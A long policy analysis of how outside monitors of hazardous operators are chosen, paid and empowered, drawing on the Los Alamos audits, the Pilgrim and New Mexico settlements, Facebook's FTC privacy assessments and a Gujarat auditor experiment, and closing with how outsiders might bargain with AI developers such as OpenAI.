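Los Alamos National Laboratory's *DOE/CCNS Consent Decree & Settlement Agreement* records that the laboratory rejected the finding of violation and did not change the compliance certificate it had sent to the EPA for 1996, but carried out most of the auditors' technical recommendations. Some of the changes began during the audit.

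The EPA did not fully support the auditors either. Till's team said auditors must be able to check quantities of radioactive material against original records. The EPA replied that the relevant section of the regulation required only a list of the materials used. The auditors wrote that they did not understand the reply, and IEER argued that a different section clearly required records good enough for an independent audit. IEER seems right that nobody can check an emissions estimate without knowing the quantity of material it was based on. But the audit was non-binding, so it could not settle what the regulation required. The court could have settled this, but the decree it had approved did not require it to.

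### Two findings of compliance and a dispute over the last

In the second audit, which ran from May to December 2000, Till found that the laboratory had complied in 1999 and praised it for dealing with the earlier problems. RAC also credited CCNS with helping to design the audits. The auditors had opened the process, including site visits, to state and tribal representatives and the public.

IEER, usually a critic of the losing side, called the audit thorough and its openness exemplary. Its one major objection, in Makhijani and Franke (2000), *Final Report of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research*, was that the finding should have been conditional because the laboratory still had not analysed the uncertainty in its dose estimates. IEER did not expect such an analysis to put the dose over the limit. The highest estimate was 0.32 millirem, about 3 percent of the limit. But the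 main beam of the laboratory's particle accelerator, which had produced more than 90 percent of emissions during the 1990s, did not run in 1999, so the audit provided little evidence about a year of full operation.

The auditors also examined a question that IEER had pressed from the start. The laboratory's EPA-approved computer model assumed flat ground, but Los Alamos is built among mesas and canyons. Till's team ran a second model that allowed for the terrain, using emissions from a single source. About 6 percent of its results were higher than those of the flat-ground model, and five were more than twice as high. The flat-ground model therefore gave cautious estimates in most places but not everywhere. No regulation required this work. According to Makhijani and Arends, the EPA later agreed to look at how the flat-ground model should be validated, so the audit may have had some effect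 beyond Los Alamos.

Till's third report, in October 2002, found the laboratory in compliance for 2001, with no substantive deficiencies. This meant that there would be no fourth audit. IEER accepted that the dose was very probably under the limit but rejected the rest. Makhijani and Franke (2002), in *Report of the Monitoring Team*, listed four deficiencies that they thought Till should have found:

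- The laboratory had no quality checks on the figures that its many facilities supplied about their use of radioactive material.
- Its air samplers might miss raised levels of plutonium-238 in some cases.
- Work to characterise waste at one site needed continuous air monitoring.
- Homes on North Mesa needed another sampling station.

Till's team and IEER disagreed on the first point about whom to audit. Till's team examined the laboratory group that collected the figures and calculated the doses, and found its procedures satisfactory. IEER replied that the rule applied to the whole laboratory. The group did not look at the facilities' logbooks and lacked the expertise to judge hundreds of different experiments, so it could process wrong figures correctly without knowing they were wrong.

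IEER had the better argument here. Till's own report called it highly important to ensure the quality of those figures. After the second audit he had suggested a database for the whole laboratory, with the facilities closely involved, but the laboratory dropped the idea because facility staff preferred to leave data entry to the central group. Whether the problem justified a fourth audit is less clear, since everyone agreed that the doses were low. IEER had worked for the plaintiffs and would have been paid to watch a fourth audit, so it was not a neutral judge. RAC would have been paid to carry one out, so Till had no financial reason to stop.

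CCNS then found a more serious problem in Till's draft of the third report. A 1996 agreement between the EPA and the Energy Department had let the laboratory estimate emissions from minor sources instead of measuring them periodically, but the agencies ended it in 1999. According to CCNS's *Dispute Resolution Process Begins Over LANL Air Emissions*, the draft cited the agreement more than 40 times, and neither the department nor the laboratory mentioned in their comments that it had ended. CCNS says it had asked the auditors to check the agreement's status and they did not. CCNS learned that the agreement had ended through a Freedom of Information Act request to the EPA.

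If this account is right, the auditors assessed the laboratory partly against an exemption that had lapsed, and the people who knew this did not tell them. The decree gave the auditors access to whatever facilities and data they requested, but it did not clearly require the department to volunteer information that would change the result. Till's team could also have settled the question with a phone call, as Makhijani did in December 2002, when an EPA official confirmed that nothing had replaced the agreement.

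CCNS opened the decree's dispute process in April 2003, claiming that the laboratory had violated the Act from 2000 through 2002. On 16 October Judge James Parker ruled that the decree had terminated. CCNS could still bring a new suit over later violations, but it would no longer have paid experts taking part in the audit.

By then, the audits mattered more to the laboratory than the parties had planned. Makhijani and Franke (2002), in *Comments of the Monitoring Team on the Third Independent Audit*, wrote that the laboratory had decided to use them in certifying its own compliance. It had refused to change its certificate after an unfavourable audit, but was now relying on favourable ones. Future plaintiffs could prevent this selective use with a decree that lets the operator cite an audit only if it also accepts adverse findings.

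What the audits achieved is easier to trace than what CASE achieved at Comanche Peak. An outside auditor found that the laboratory could not account for its radioactive material. The laboratory then improved its records, and the same auditor checked the result twice. IEER, the harshest critic of the third audit, agreed that the inventories had started to improve during the first audit. No one showed that the audits measurably reduced anybody's radiation dose.

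### State governments as monitors

A state brings its own lawyers, inspectors and legal powers to a negotiation. Massachusetts used these at Pilgrim, a closed nuclear plant in Plymouth. In 2018 the plant's owner, Entergy, applied to transfer its licence to Holtec, which would dismantle the plant. The state asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing in February 2019 and later filed two lawsuits, according to *AG Healey, Baker-Polito Administration Reach Agreement with Holtec* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office).

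The NRC staff approved the transfer before the case ended, and the companies completed it in August 2019. The approval remained provisional because of the challenges, so the state's leverage was the chance, perhaps a small one, of undoing a finished sale. Massachusetts also had powers outside the NRC. According to World Nuclear News' *Holtec now able to progress Pilgrim decommissioning*, the settlement of 16 June 2020 also ended several challenges Holtec had brought over the conditions in the plant's state water permit.

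The state withdrew its petition and lawsuits. Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Settlement Agreement* is a contract between the state and two Holtec companies, and its most useful terms are numerical:

- The cleanup trust fund must not fall below $193.3 million for most of the job, and Holtec has 30 days to refill it if it does, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) reported.
- Another $38.4 million must stay in trust until the spent fuel has left the state, and Holtec must carry $30 million of pollution insurance, according to Utility Dive.
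- Radiation left at the site must meet a limit of 10 millirem from all sources of exposure, compared with the federal limit of 25. This comes from *Holtec International and Commonwealth of Massachusetts Reach Settlement Agreement*, a local news report, which adds that Holtec will help fund three state agencies and give the Attorney General regular updates.

A required fund balance is easier to enforce than an audit finding. At Los Alamos, two teams of experts could look at the same records and disagree about whether a deficiency was "substantive", whereas at Pilgrim the state only has to read an account statement and count 30 days. But a balance requirement works only for risks that somebody could quantify in advance, and the state cannot detect careless work or a frightened inspector from a fund balance.

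The NRC had no part in the agreement, and wrote that it took no position on the substance and was not bound by the terms. The parties did not file the agreement in the licensing case, so no licensing board examined whether it was good for the public. The state has to enforce the agreement if Holtec breaks it.

New Mexico reached its agreement before the plant was built. Louisiana Energy Services (LES) applied in December 2003 to build a uranium enrichment plant in Lea County. Enrichment produces large amounts of depleted uranium, which is toxic and radioactive, and the state feared that this waste would stay in New Mexico. The state's Environment Department and its Attorney General both became parties to the licensing hearing, but they gained little from it. "We have been shut out on every issue", Governor Bill Richardson said in a statement quoted by the Nuclear Information and Resource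 Service (NIRS), which also opposed the plant.

The first version of the agreement, printed in NRC's *Settlement Agreement*, said that LES would accept enforceable limits on storing and disposing of depleted uranium. NIRS put the storage limit at about 5,000 cylinders of roughly 14 tons each, or around 70,000 tons in total. An inspector can check this limit by counting, as with Holtec's trust fund. The state bargained for and obtained a limit on a subject that, by its account, the hearing had refused to consider.

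The parties had written the first version of the agreement for the NRC to enforce, according to an NRC meeting summary, but the agency apparently would not enforce all of it. The parties then revised the agreement and, on 27 July 2005, asked the licensing board to approve a settlement.

The judges agreed sixteen days later, in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission order that also accepted the withdrawal of both state parties.

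This was almost as quick as at Comanche Peak, but it did much less harm to the other opponents. NIRS and another group, Public Citizen, were already parties, so the hearing continued without the state. They kept fighting over the disposal of depleted uranium, and in June 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still considering their petition for review. The groups got rulings on their objections but did not stop the plant. The agency issued the licence on 23 June, after licensing board decisions in LES's favour, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*.

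At Pilgrim, too, a local group called Pilgrim Watch had filed its own petition, and the NRC kept considering it after Massachusetts withdrew. Unlike CFUR in Texas, the groups in New Mexico and Massachusetts had paid to keep their own cases going, so they could continue when their state withdrew.

### How far the documented cases can mislead

| Agreement | What the opponents gave up | What the operator promised | Who checks | What is known of the result |
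|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad Cities, 1972 | Two lawsuits and the injunctions | A closed cooling system and notices when the plant ran without it | The utilities report on themselves | The agreement set deadlines of 1974 and 1975 |
| Los Alamos, 1997 | Claims over past violations | Up to four audits, with paid experts for the plaintiffs | RAC, watched by IEER | One finding of violation, two of compliance, and better records |
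| New Mexico enrichment plant, 2005 | The state's part in the licensing hearing | Limits on storing and disposing of depleted uranium | Mainly the state | The NRC licensed the plant in 2006 |
| Pilgrim, 2020 | An NRC petition and two lawsuits | Minimum funds, a stricter radiation limit and regular updates | The state | The other opponent's petition stayed open |

Only the Los Alamos agreement has a good record of what the monitors found and how the operator responded. The documents from the other three mostly date from the signing or soon after, when both sides had reason to praise the deal, so they are good evidence of what the operators promised but not of whether they did it.

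The Los Alamos record exists because the decree funded expert reports, which CCNS published. An agreement whose monitor ran out of money after a year would leave a much smaller record, so failed agreements are probably harder to find than successful ones. CCNS had also won a ruling on liability before it bargained, and Massachusetts and New Mexico had the resources of a state. A small group with a doubtful case and no money is unlikely to get terms like theirs.

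The evidence can also be biased in the other direction, because disputes produce motions and press releases. Much of what is known about the Energy Department's behaviour at Los Alamos comes from CCNS's complaints. A company that quietly fixed whatever its monitor found might leave almost no public record.

Nobody has a full count of these agreements, so their success rate is unknown. A researcher could get a fairer sample by selecting agreements at the time of signing, such as every settlement that NRC licensing boards approved in a given decade, and following each one whether or not anyone wrote about it again. The Justice Department's Federal Register notices of proposed consent decrees, like the one for Los Alamos, would provide a second list.

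## Which terms decide whether a monitor finds and reports problems?

Because there is no representative sample of monitoring agreements, the best evidence about individual terms comes from two other kinds of outside review. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured the effect. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made Facebook hire outside privacy assessors and had to rewrite the terms seven years later.

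### Scope

An agreement can give the monitor a closed list of subjects to examine or a general mandate, such as anything that affects safety. A list is cheaper, and the operator cannot deny that a listed subject is covered. A general mandate leads to more arguments about what is covered, but it lets the monitor pursue a problem that nobody foresaw. A sensible compromise is a list of compulsory subjects plus a budget for any others the monitor wants to add.

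Facebook's case shows that the wording of the monitor's task matters just as much. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required the company to run a privacy programme and hire an outside professional to assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company and how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they were working with "sufficient effectiveness". An assessor who found a serious weakness could refuse to certify, but the order did not require the assessor to report any problems.

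Facebook also had a lot of control over the standard it was assessed against. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, a company under assessment picked its own standard and could change it between assessments, as Facebook had. The accounting firm PwC, which assessed Facebook, followed professional guidelines that required only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so written policies often counted as evidence. The FTC called the assessments "audits" in a letter to a member of the public defending the settlement (FTC 2012). But an audit tests a company against fixed criteria, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, while these assessments tested Facebook against a standard it had set itself. Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that they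 were attestations, which rely on the company's own assertions. PwC's report on 2015 to 2017, published in redacted form as PwC (2018), has a section headed "Management's Assertion".

In that report PwC found that Facebook's controls were working effectively enough. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users, as the privacy group EPIC (2018) noted when it obtained the report. The consultancy allegedly got the data from the developer of a personality quiz, Renda reported for Courthouse News. PwC may not have known, because the 2012 order did not expressly require Facebook to tell its assessor about such incidents. PwC had been certifying that Facebook maintained a reasonable privacy programme. In July 2019 the government alleged in court that Facebook had failed to do so, according to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*.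 Facebook settled, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

The settlement brought a new order, FTC (2019), with much tighter terms for the assessor.

| Term | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor reports | The controls, with a certificate that they work | How well each part of the programme works, and any gaps or weaknesses |
| Evidence | Generally accepted professional procedures | Specific evidence, with reasons why it is enough; management's word cannot be the main basis |
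| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No express duty | All material facts, and a report on each privacy incident within 30 days of confirming it |
| Who chooses the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| Who receives the report | The FTC gets the first one, and later ones on request | The FTC gets every one within ten days |

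The new assessor, Protiviti, did report gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. For example, Facebook still needed to "fully establish and mature" its independent privacy oversight. The new wording probably helped, since it required Protiviti to look for gaps. But Protiviti was also a different firm, assessing a new programme in its first six months, when weaknesses are to be expected, so the findings cannot be attributed to the wording alone.

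The scope clause is failing if the monitor's reports list controls but never name a weakness, while journalists or regulators keep finding weaknesses.

### Access and notice

An operator can offer scheduled, short-notice or surprise visits. Advance notice is useful at a hazardous site, where a visitor may need safety training, an escort and a meeting with a particular engineer. But it also gives the operator time to make conditions look better than usual. In Gujarat, auditors and factories agreed on visit dates in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution filters or run its boiler more gently that day.

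An agreement can vary the notice required before a visit according to what the monitor wants to check. The 48 hours' notice that CASE had to give at Comanche Peak is fine for reviewing old files, but too long for checking whether a night shift has enough staff. An agreement could allow a set number of surprise visits each year alongside the scheduled ones. If the scheduled visits always go better than the surprise ones, the monitor should stop relying on the scheduled visits.

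An agreement can either give the monitor a right to request documents or require the operator to volunteer them. A right to request is easier to enforce, because the monitor can prove that it asked. But it helps only a monitor that knows what to ask for, which was part of the problem with the expired exemption at Los Alamos. Facebook's 2019 order requires the company to disclose every material fact and to hand over all relevant material that isn't covered by a reasonable claim of legal privilege. The company could use that exception to hide its worst news by sending it through its lawyers. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring a dated list of everything the operator withholds, with the reasons. If the monitor keeps learning about incidents from the press, the access clause isn't working.

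### Staff interviews

The main choices about interviews are who picks the interviewees and who else is in the room. Operators often want a company lawyer present to correct mistakes and protect confidential information. But an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a defect is unlikely to say so in front of the company's lawyer. Private interviews are therefore the better default, and employees who want a representative can bring their own.

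The monitor should also choose whom to interview from a full staff list that includes contractors and shift workers. If the operator chooses, it will probably pick people who interview well. Facebook's 2019 order lists interviews among the evidence an assessor can cite but sets no rules for conducting them. It does provide for the assessor to meet independent directors every quarter without management present.

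Suspicious signs include several interviewees giving an answer in almost the same words, or a list of interviewees drawn mostly from the compliance department.

### Who chooses and pays the monitor

In most audit markets, the audited company hires and pays the auditor, so an honest auditor may lose the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

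They worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not stay with one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. A proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

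The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
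- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles from boilers, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors had placed 73 percent of their readings just below the limit, where they looked believable and drew little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

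Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of their work and not just from better firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, often without getting below the limit. An honest report was riskiest for these plants because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's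 electricity, for the worst readings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but they had not randomised that change. They also warned that the effects might fade after two years if the back-checkers started colluding with the auditors.

#### What a single complex facility can copy

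A reactor or a weapons laboratory is a single site, so nobody can assign auditors across hundreds of similar plants and compare their results. Few people may be qualified to review it. The parties can still choose a monitor at random from a list they have both accepted, although the operator will have helped write that list.

Back-checks are harder to copy, and are best kept for things people can measure or count, such as emissions, test results and missing signatures. A second team can measure the smoke from the same boiler ten days later and expect a similar figure. But two experts may honestly disagree about whether managers understand the root causes of their mistakes, and a bonus for matching the second expert would reward guessing what that expert thinks. Frequent reassignment would also waste knowledge, since a monitor may need months to learn a complex site. Duflo and colleagues suggest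 assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is costly.

The payment terms carry over much better. The operator can pay into an account it does not control, and the parties can agree in advance on a fee that covers the work. The operator should not be able to dismiss the monitor over an unfavorable report.

India has since copied part of the experiment. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. They also require a supervising agency to monitor the auditors' performance, without setting how many audits it must repeat. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on each other, since random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for an honest audit. Their results are therefore weak evidence for the national scheme until the guidelines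 fill these gaps.

In an intermediate option, the operator chooses the monitor and an outsider approves the choice. The outsider's veto keeps out unqualified or obviously compromised candidates, but the approved monitor still owes the job to the company. The FTC had an absolute veto over Facebook's assessor in 2012, and this did not prevent PwC's favourable report.

Giving the monitor too much independence from the client also causes problems. In *Corporate Crime* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office examined monitors at companies that had reached deferred prosecution or similar agreements with the Justice Department. Of the 42 monitors these companies had hired, 23 had once worked for the department. More than half of the 13 companies whose representatives the office interviewed raised concerns about their monitor's cost, scope or amount of work. They were also unsure whether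 prosecutors would help resolve such disputes. Thirteen companies are too few to represent the rest, and companies that pay for a monitor have a reason to complain. The study also did not measure whether monitors reduced wrongdoing. But it suggests that an agreement needs a yearly work plan, a budget, and a neutral person who can settle disputes over the bills.

A fee well below the cost of the work is the clearest warning sign that a monitor may not find or report problems, and it can be seen before the monitor writes anything. Another sign is a cluster of results just inside the permitted limit.

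### Confidentiality and publication

The monitor may need to see information that the operator legitimately keeps secret, such as security plans and trade secrets. The simplest rule lets the operator decide what is confidential, which encourages it to be open with the monitor but also lets it suppress criticism. A fixed list of protected categories, with an arbitrator for disputes as at Diablo Canyon, takes longer to negotiate but is much safer.

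The regulator should be able to see everything, whatever the rule for the public. Facebook's assessor may not withhold documents from the FTC on grounds of confidentiality, trade secrets or legal privilege. The Indian rules, by contrast, require auditors to keep all information about a project strictly confidential, and the government can permanently bar an auditor who discloses it without authority. Auditors must also report violations, but one who is unsure what counts as authorised may decide to say less. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency could weaken the auditors' credibility and public participation.

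The parties decide separately how much of the monitor's report to publish. They can publish the whole report, publish a summary, or give the operator a right to redact defined kinds of information first. Full publication puts the most pressure on the operator, but it may make the monitor write more cautiously and staff speak less freely.

Under the FTC's orders against Facebook, the public had to obtain the privacy assessments through freedom-of-information requests. EPIC got the 2017 assessment this way. MLex later requested Protiviti's first report, and after four months had only a heavily redacted copy. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, wrote that nobody could judge from this copy whether Facebook was fully complying. The FTC had agreed to the redactions Facebook asked for, which included the details of the gaps and weaknesses.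 Facebook's privacy chief, Michel Protti, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the settlement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy, but readers could not check this claim against the redacted report.

A better clause would set a publication date and give the operator a few weeks to propose redactions, each with a reason. The monitor would also publish a short summary that the operator could not edit, stating how serious each finding was and whether the operator had fixed the problem. If readers of the published version cannot tell whether the monitor found anything serious, the operator has too much control over the text.

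### Escalation and deadlines

Monitors and operators will disagree, so the agreement should specify who decides and by when. Disputes typically go first to the plant's managers, then to senior executives or independent directors, and finally to a regulator, judge or arbitrator. Starting with the managers settles misunderstandings quickly and at low cost, but working through every step can be too slow for an urgent hazard. The agreement can therefore let the monitor skip steps when it certifies an immediate danger.

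The parties also have to decide whether work continues during a dispute. An operator who can keep working can win by finishing the job, but a monitor who can stop all work can impose expensive delays over a weak objection. A fair compromise is to pause, for a short fixed period, only work that nobody could later inspect or reverse, such as covering a suspect weld with concrete. CASE had no power to pause such work at Comanche Peak.

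The final decision-maker should be independent of both sides and of the decision under review. Under India's rules, an official's report prevails if it conflicts with an auditor's. This settles conflicts quickly but lets an official who is too close to a company override an accurate audit. Requiring officials to give written reasons would make such overrides harder.

Deadlines are easy to check. If the number of overdue disputes keeps growing, or the operator routinely answers on the last day without addressing the objection, the operator has little to lose by waiting.

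### Remedies and the price of hiding a problem

Suppose an operator discovers a fault that nobody else knows about. By hiding it, the operator avoids the cost of repairs and delay. It also risks a penalty if someone finds out. Let G be the gain from hiding the fault, p the chance of detection, and F the penalty for concealment:

- Expected result of hiding the fault: G − (p × F)
- Result of disclosing it, counted as the baseline: 0
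- Disclosure pays if p × F > G, which means F > G ÷ p

If an operator would gain $5 million by hiding a fault and had a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $25 million ($5 million ÷ 0.2) for hiding the fault to lose money on average.

Better monitoring reduces the penalty needed. If the monitor can raise the chance of detection to 40 percent, the threshold falls from $25 million to $12.5 million. At the original 20 percent chance, the threshold would be $20 million if detection forced the operator to give up its whole gain, because it would then keep the $5 million only 80 percent of the time. The $25 million threshold is safer, since an operator that has already started selling electricity may never have to give back the money it made.

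Penalizing operators for reporting their own faults raises the penalty needed to deter concealment. If the agreement charges $1 million for a self-reported fault, hiding the fault saves the operator $6 million, and the penalty for concealment must exceed $30 million. The agreement should therefore charge little or nothing for prompt reports. The regulator can still act on a serious underlying violation, so operators keep a reason to prevent faults.

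A fixed penalty stops working when delay becomes more expensive. Suppose the parties set it at $30 million and a certain repair takes ten days:

| Stage | Cost of delay per day | Gain from hiding the fault | Penalty needed at 20% detection | Is $30 million enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early construction | $500,000 | $5 million | Above $25 million | Yes |
| Ready to start | $3 million | $30 million | Above $150 million | No |

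In the second case the operator would lose nothing by hiding the fault even if detection were certain, so more monitoring could not make the fixed penalty an effective deterrent. The $3 million figure is close to the estimated daily cost of delay at Comanche Peak. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the $25,000 fine that the NRC proposed there would deter a company from hiding a fault only if hiding it saved less than $5,000.

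The parties could instead tie the penalty to the delay avoided. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than five times the current daily cost of delay for each day saved. The parties may disagree about that cost, so they could set a schedule of daily rates in advance, with higher rates once the plant loads fuel or is ready to start.

A private contract may not be able to impose penalties this large, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above the harm caused by the breach. Statutes and government orders can impose larger ones. The FTC had no power to fine Facebook for its original conduct, but it could seek penalties for violating the 2012 order. Facebook paid $5 billion as a result, by far the largest penalty anyone had won on the FTC's behalf, according to the court in *US v Facebook Opinion Approving Deal*.

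The calculation's main weakness is that it treats a company as one person. A project manager may earn a bonus for finishing on time and leave before anyone finds the fault, so a fine on the company barely affects that manager's choice. Facebook's 2019 order tries to address this by requiring the chief executive to certify compliance every quarter. The commissioners who voted for the order stressed in FTC (2019) that a false certificate can bring personal civil and criminal penalties. However, the chief executive may rely on personal knowledge, certificates from staff and summary reports, so an executive who hasn't been told about a problem can sign honestly.

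The chance of detection is also a guess, since nobody can count the faults that stay hidden. A practical test of the penalty is the share of known faults that the operator reported before the monitor found them. If that share falls as the start-up date approaches, the penalty is probably too low.

### Duration

A fixed term is simple and lets the operator plan its costs. A term that ends with an event, such as the completion of a year of full operation or the removal of the last waste, follows the risk more closely, but it can run long if the project is delayed. CASE's five-year term ended just as Comanche Peak's second reactor was starting up, so an event-based term would have worked better there.

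The agreement can also last longer if the government alleges a breach. The FTC's 2012 order was due to end in 2032, but the 20 years would start again if the government filed a court complaint alleging a violation, unless that complaint failed. This gives a company a reason to keep complying even near the end of the term.

A monitor who serves a long term may grow too friendly with the operator. Rotating monitors reduces this risk but loses expertise. It also cannot make up for a bad payment arrangement, since Gujarat's auditors already had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports. A term is too short if it ends before serious findings are resolved. If the monitor stops finding problems while the plant keeps having incidents, a change of monitor is probably overdue.

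### Protection for employees who speak

At a minimum, the agreement needs a promise not to punish employees who talk to the monitor. At a nuclear plant, this promise overlaps with the NRC's employment rule, but a contract can also cover people the rule leaves out, such as co-owners, and release people from restrictive clauses they have already signed.

Employees also have to know about the agreement. The FTC's 2019 order requires Facebook to give copies of the order to its directors and to managers whose work it affects, and to collect signed acknowledgments. A safety agreement should go to ordinary workers too, since an electrician or inspector may see a fault long before a director does. The monitor should be able to receive concerns without passing on names, although a concern about a small team may still reveal who raised it.

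Retaliation is the hardest problem to address, because operators need to be able to dismiss people for poor work, and a worker who expects to be dismissed may raise a concern to gain protection. An agreement could send disputed dismissals to an independent investigator with a 30-day deadline and keep the worker on full pay in the meantime. This costs the operator one month's wages, which is small compared with the damage if other workers conclude that speaking up gets people fired. A sudden drop in reports after a dismissal, or a shift from signed to anonymous reports, suggests that they have reached that conclusion.

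### How to keep leverage after the hearing ends

All of these promises become easier to break once the opponent has given up the hearing. Suppose an opponent has a 5 percent chance of delaying a finished plant by 100 days, at $3 million a day. The operator's expected loss is $15 million, so it may accept monitoring that costs $2 million. After the hearing is dismissed, the operator no longer faces that loss, and it may risk only a few thousand dollars in damages if it cancels a site visit. It might still keep its promises to protect its reputation or its relations with the regulator, but the opponent controls neither.

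Drafters have four main cures.

| Cure | What the opponent or regulator can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged dismissal | Keep some objections alive until the operator completes agreed steps | It works only while the hearing is open |
| Right to reopen | Revive an objection after a serious breach | The agency may refuse |
| Court supervision | Ask a judge to order compliance | It needs a lawsuit, and the decree eventually ends |
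| Licence conditions | The regulator can fine the operator or suspend the licence | The opponent cannot make the regulator act |

Staged dismissal is the most direct option. The opponent could drop its first objection when the operator opens its files, another after the first full audit, and the last when the operator has fixed what the audit found. This keeps pressure on the operator while it is making its most expensive choices. But the operator gets less certainty, so it will probably offer less in return, and the licensing board may not want to hold a case open for the parties' convenience. The NRC's new hearing schedules of about a year leave room for only one or two stages.

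A right to reopen gives the operator more certainty at the start but protects the opponent less later. The operator can promise not to oppose reopening, but the board may still refuse. The NRC's settlement rules also require the parties to waive further steps before the board, so such a right would need the agency's express approval. Even a regulator can have trouble reopening its own order. Under its chair Lina Khan, the FTC told Facebook to show why it should not tighten its order against the company again, according to FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order*. The commissioners issued a decision in November 2024 on whether they had the authority to do so, according to the case timeline in FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

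Court supervision is usually best for an opponent that already has a lawsuit, because the opponent can go straight back to the judge, as the plaintiffs did at Los Alamos. The protection ends when the decree does, so the end date needs as much care as the access terms.

Most disputes over a new licence don't involve a lawsuit. In these disputes, an opponent could use staged dismissal until the agency is ready to issue the licence. It could also have the main access rights written into the licence as conditions, in addition to having its own contract. Licence conditions can also bind a later owner, who may never have signed the settlement.

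An opponent with a weak case may get none of these protections. It then has to decide whether to give up its hearing for a few years of access that the operator could end early with little penalty.

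## Who could bargain with an AI developer, and over what?

Opponents of a reactor can bargain because the law gives them a hearing that they can agree to drop. No country appears to hold contested licensing hearings for frontier AI. An American company can train and release a model without a federal licence. EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", but the developer can sell the model without waiting for approval. China comes closest to licensing, since many companies there must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. But only the company and the regulator take part, so a citizens' group has no case to settle.

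Leverage over an AI developer therefore has to come from something else the developer wants or fears. In the United States it has come mostly from state attorneys general, who supervise charities and enforce consumer protection law. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in return for promises about safety and governance. California sued OpenAI about a year later.

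### Why a licensing law might not be enough

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain capability level and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and audit applicants.

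In September 2025, the two senators turned to compulsory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Energy Department would test the most advanced models, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. This would work much like a licence, although the bill calls it an evaluation programme. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

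Neither proposal had become law by November 2026. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Congress had also not passed a comprehensive AI regulation bill that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both supported. Bills that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

Even if Congress did require licences, outsiders might have nothing to bargain with. Reactor opponents have leverage because a separate provision of the Atomic Energy Act gives people the right to a hearing if a licence may affect their interests. Neither the senators' framework nor their bill appears to include an equivalent. If Congress added one, it would also have to decide who could request a hearing. People near a reactor can cite how close they live to it, but an AI model can harm someone on another continent. A rule based on location would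 therefore make little sense, and admitting anyone with an internet connection would be unworkable.

### What OpenAI needed from two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

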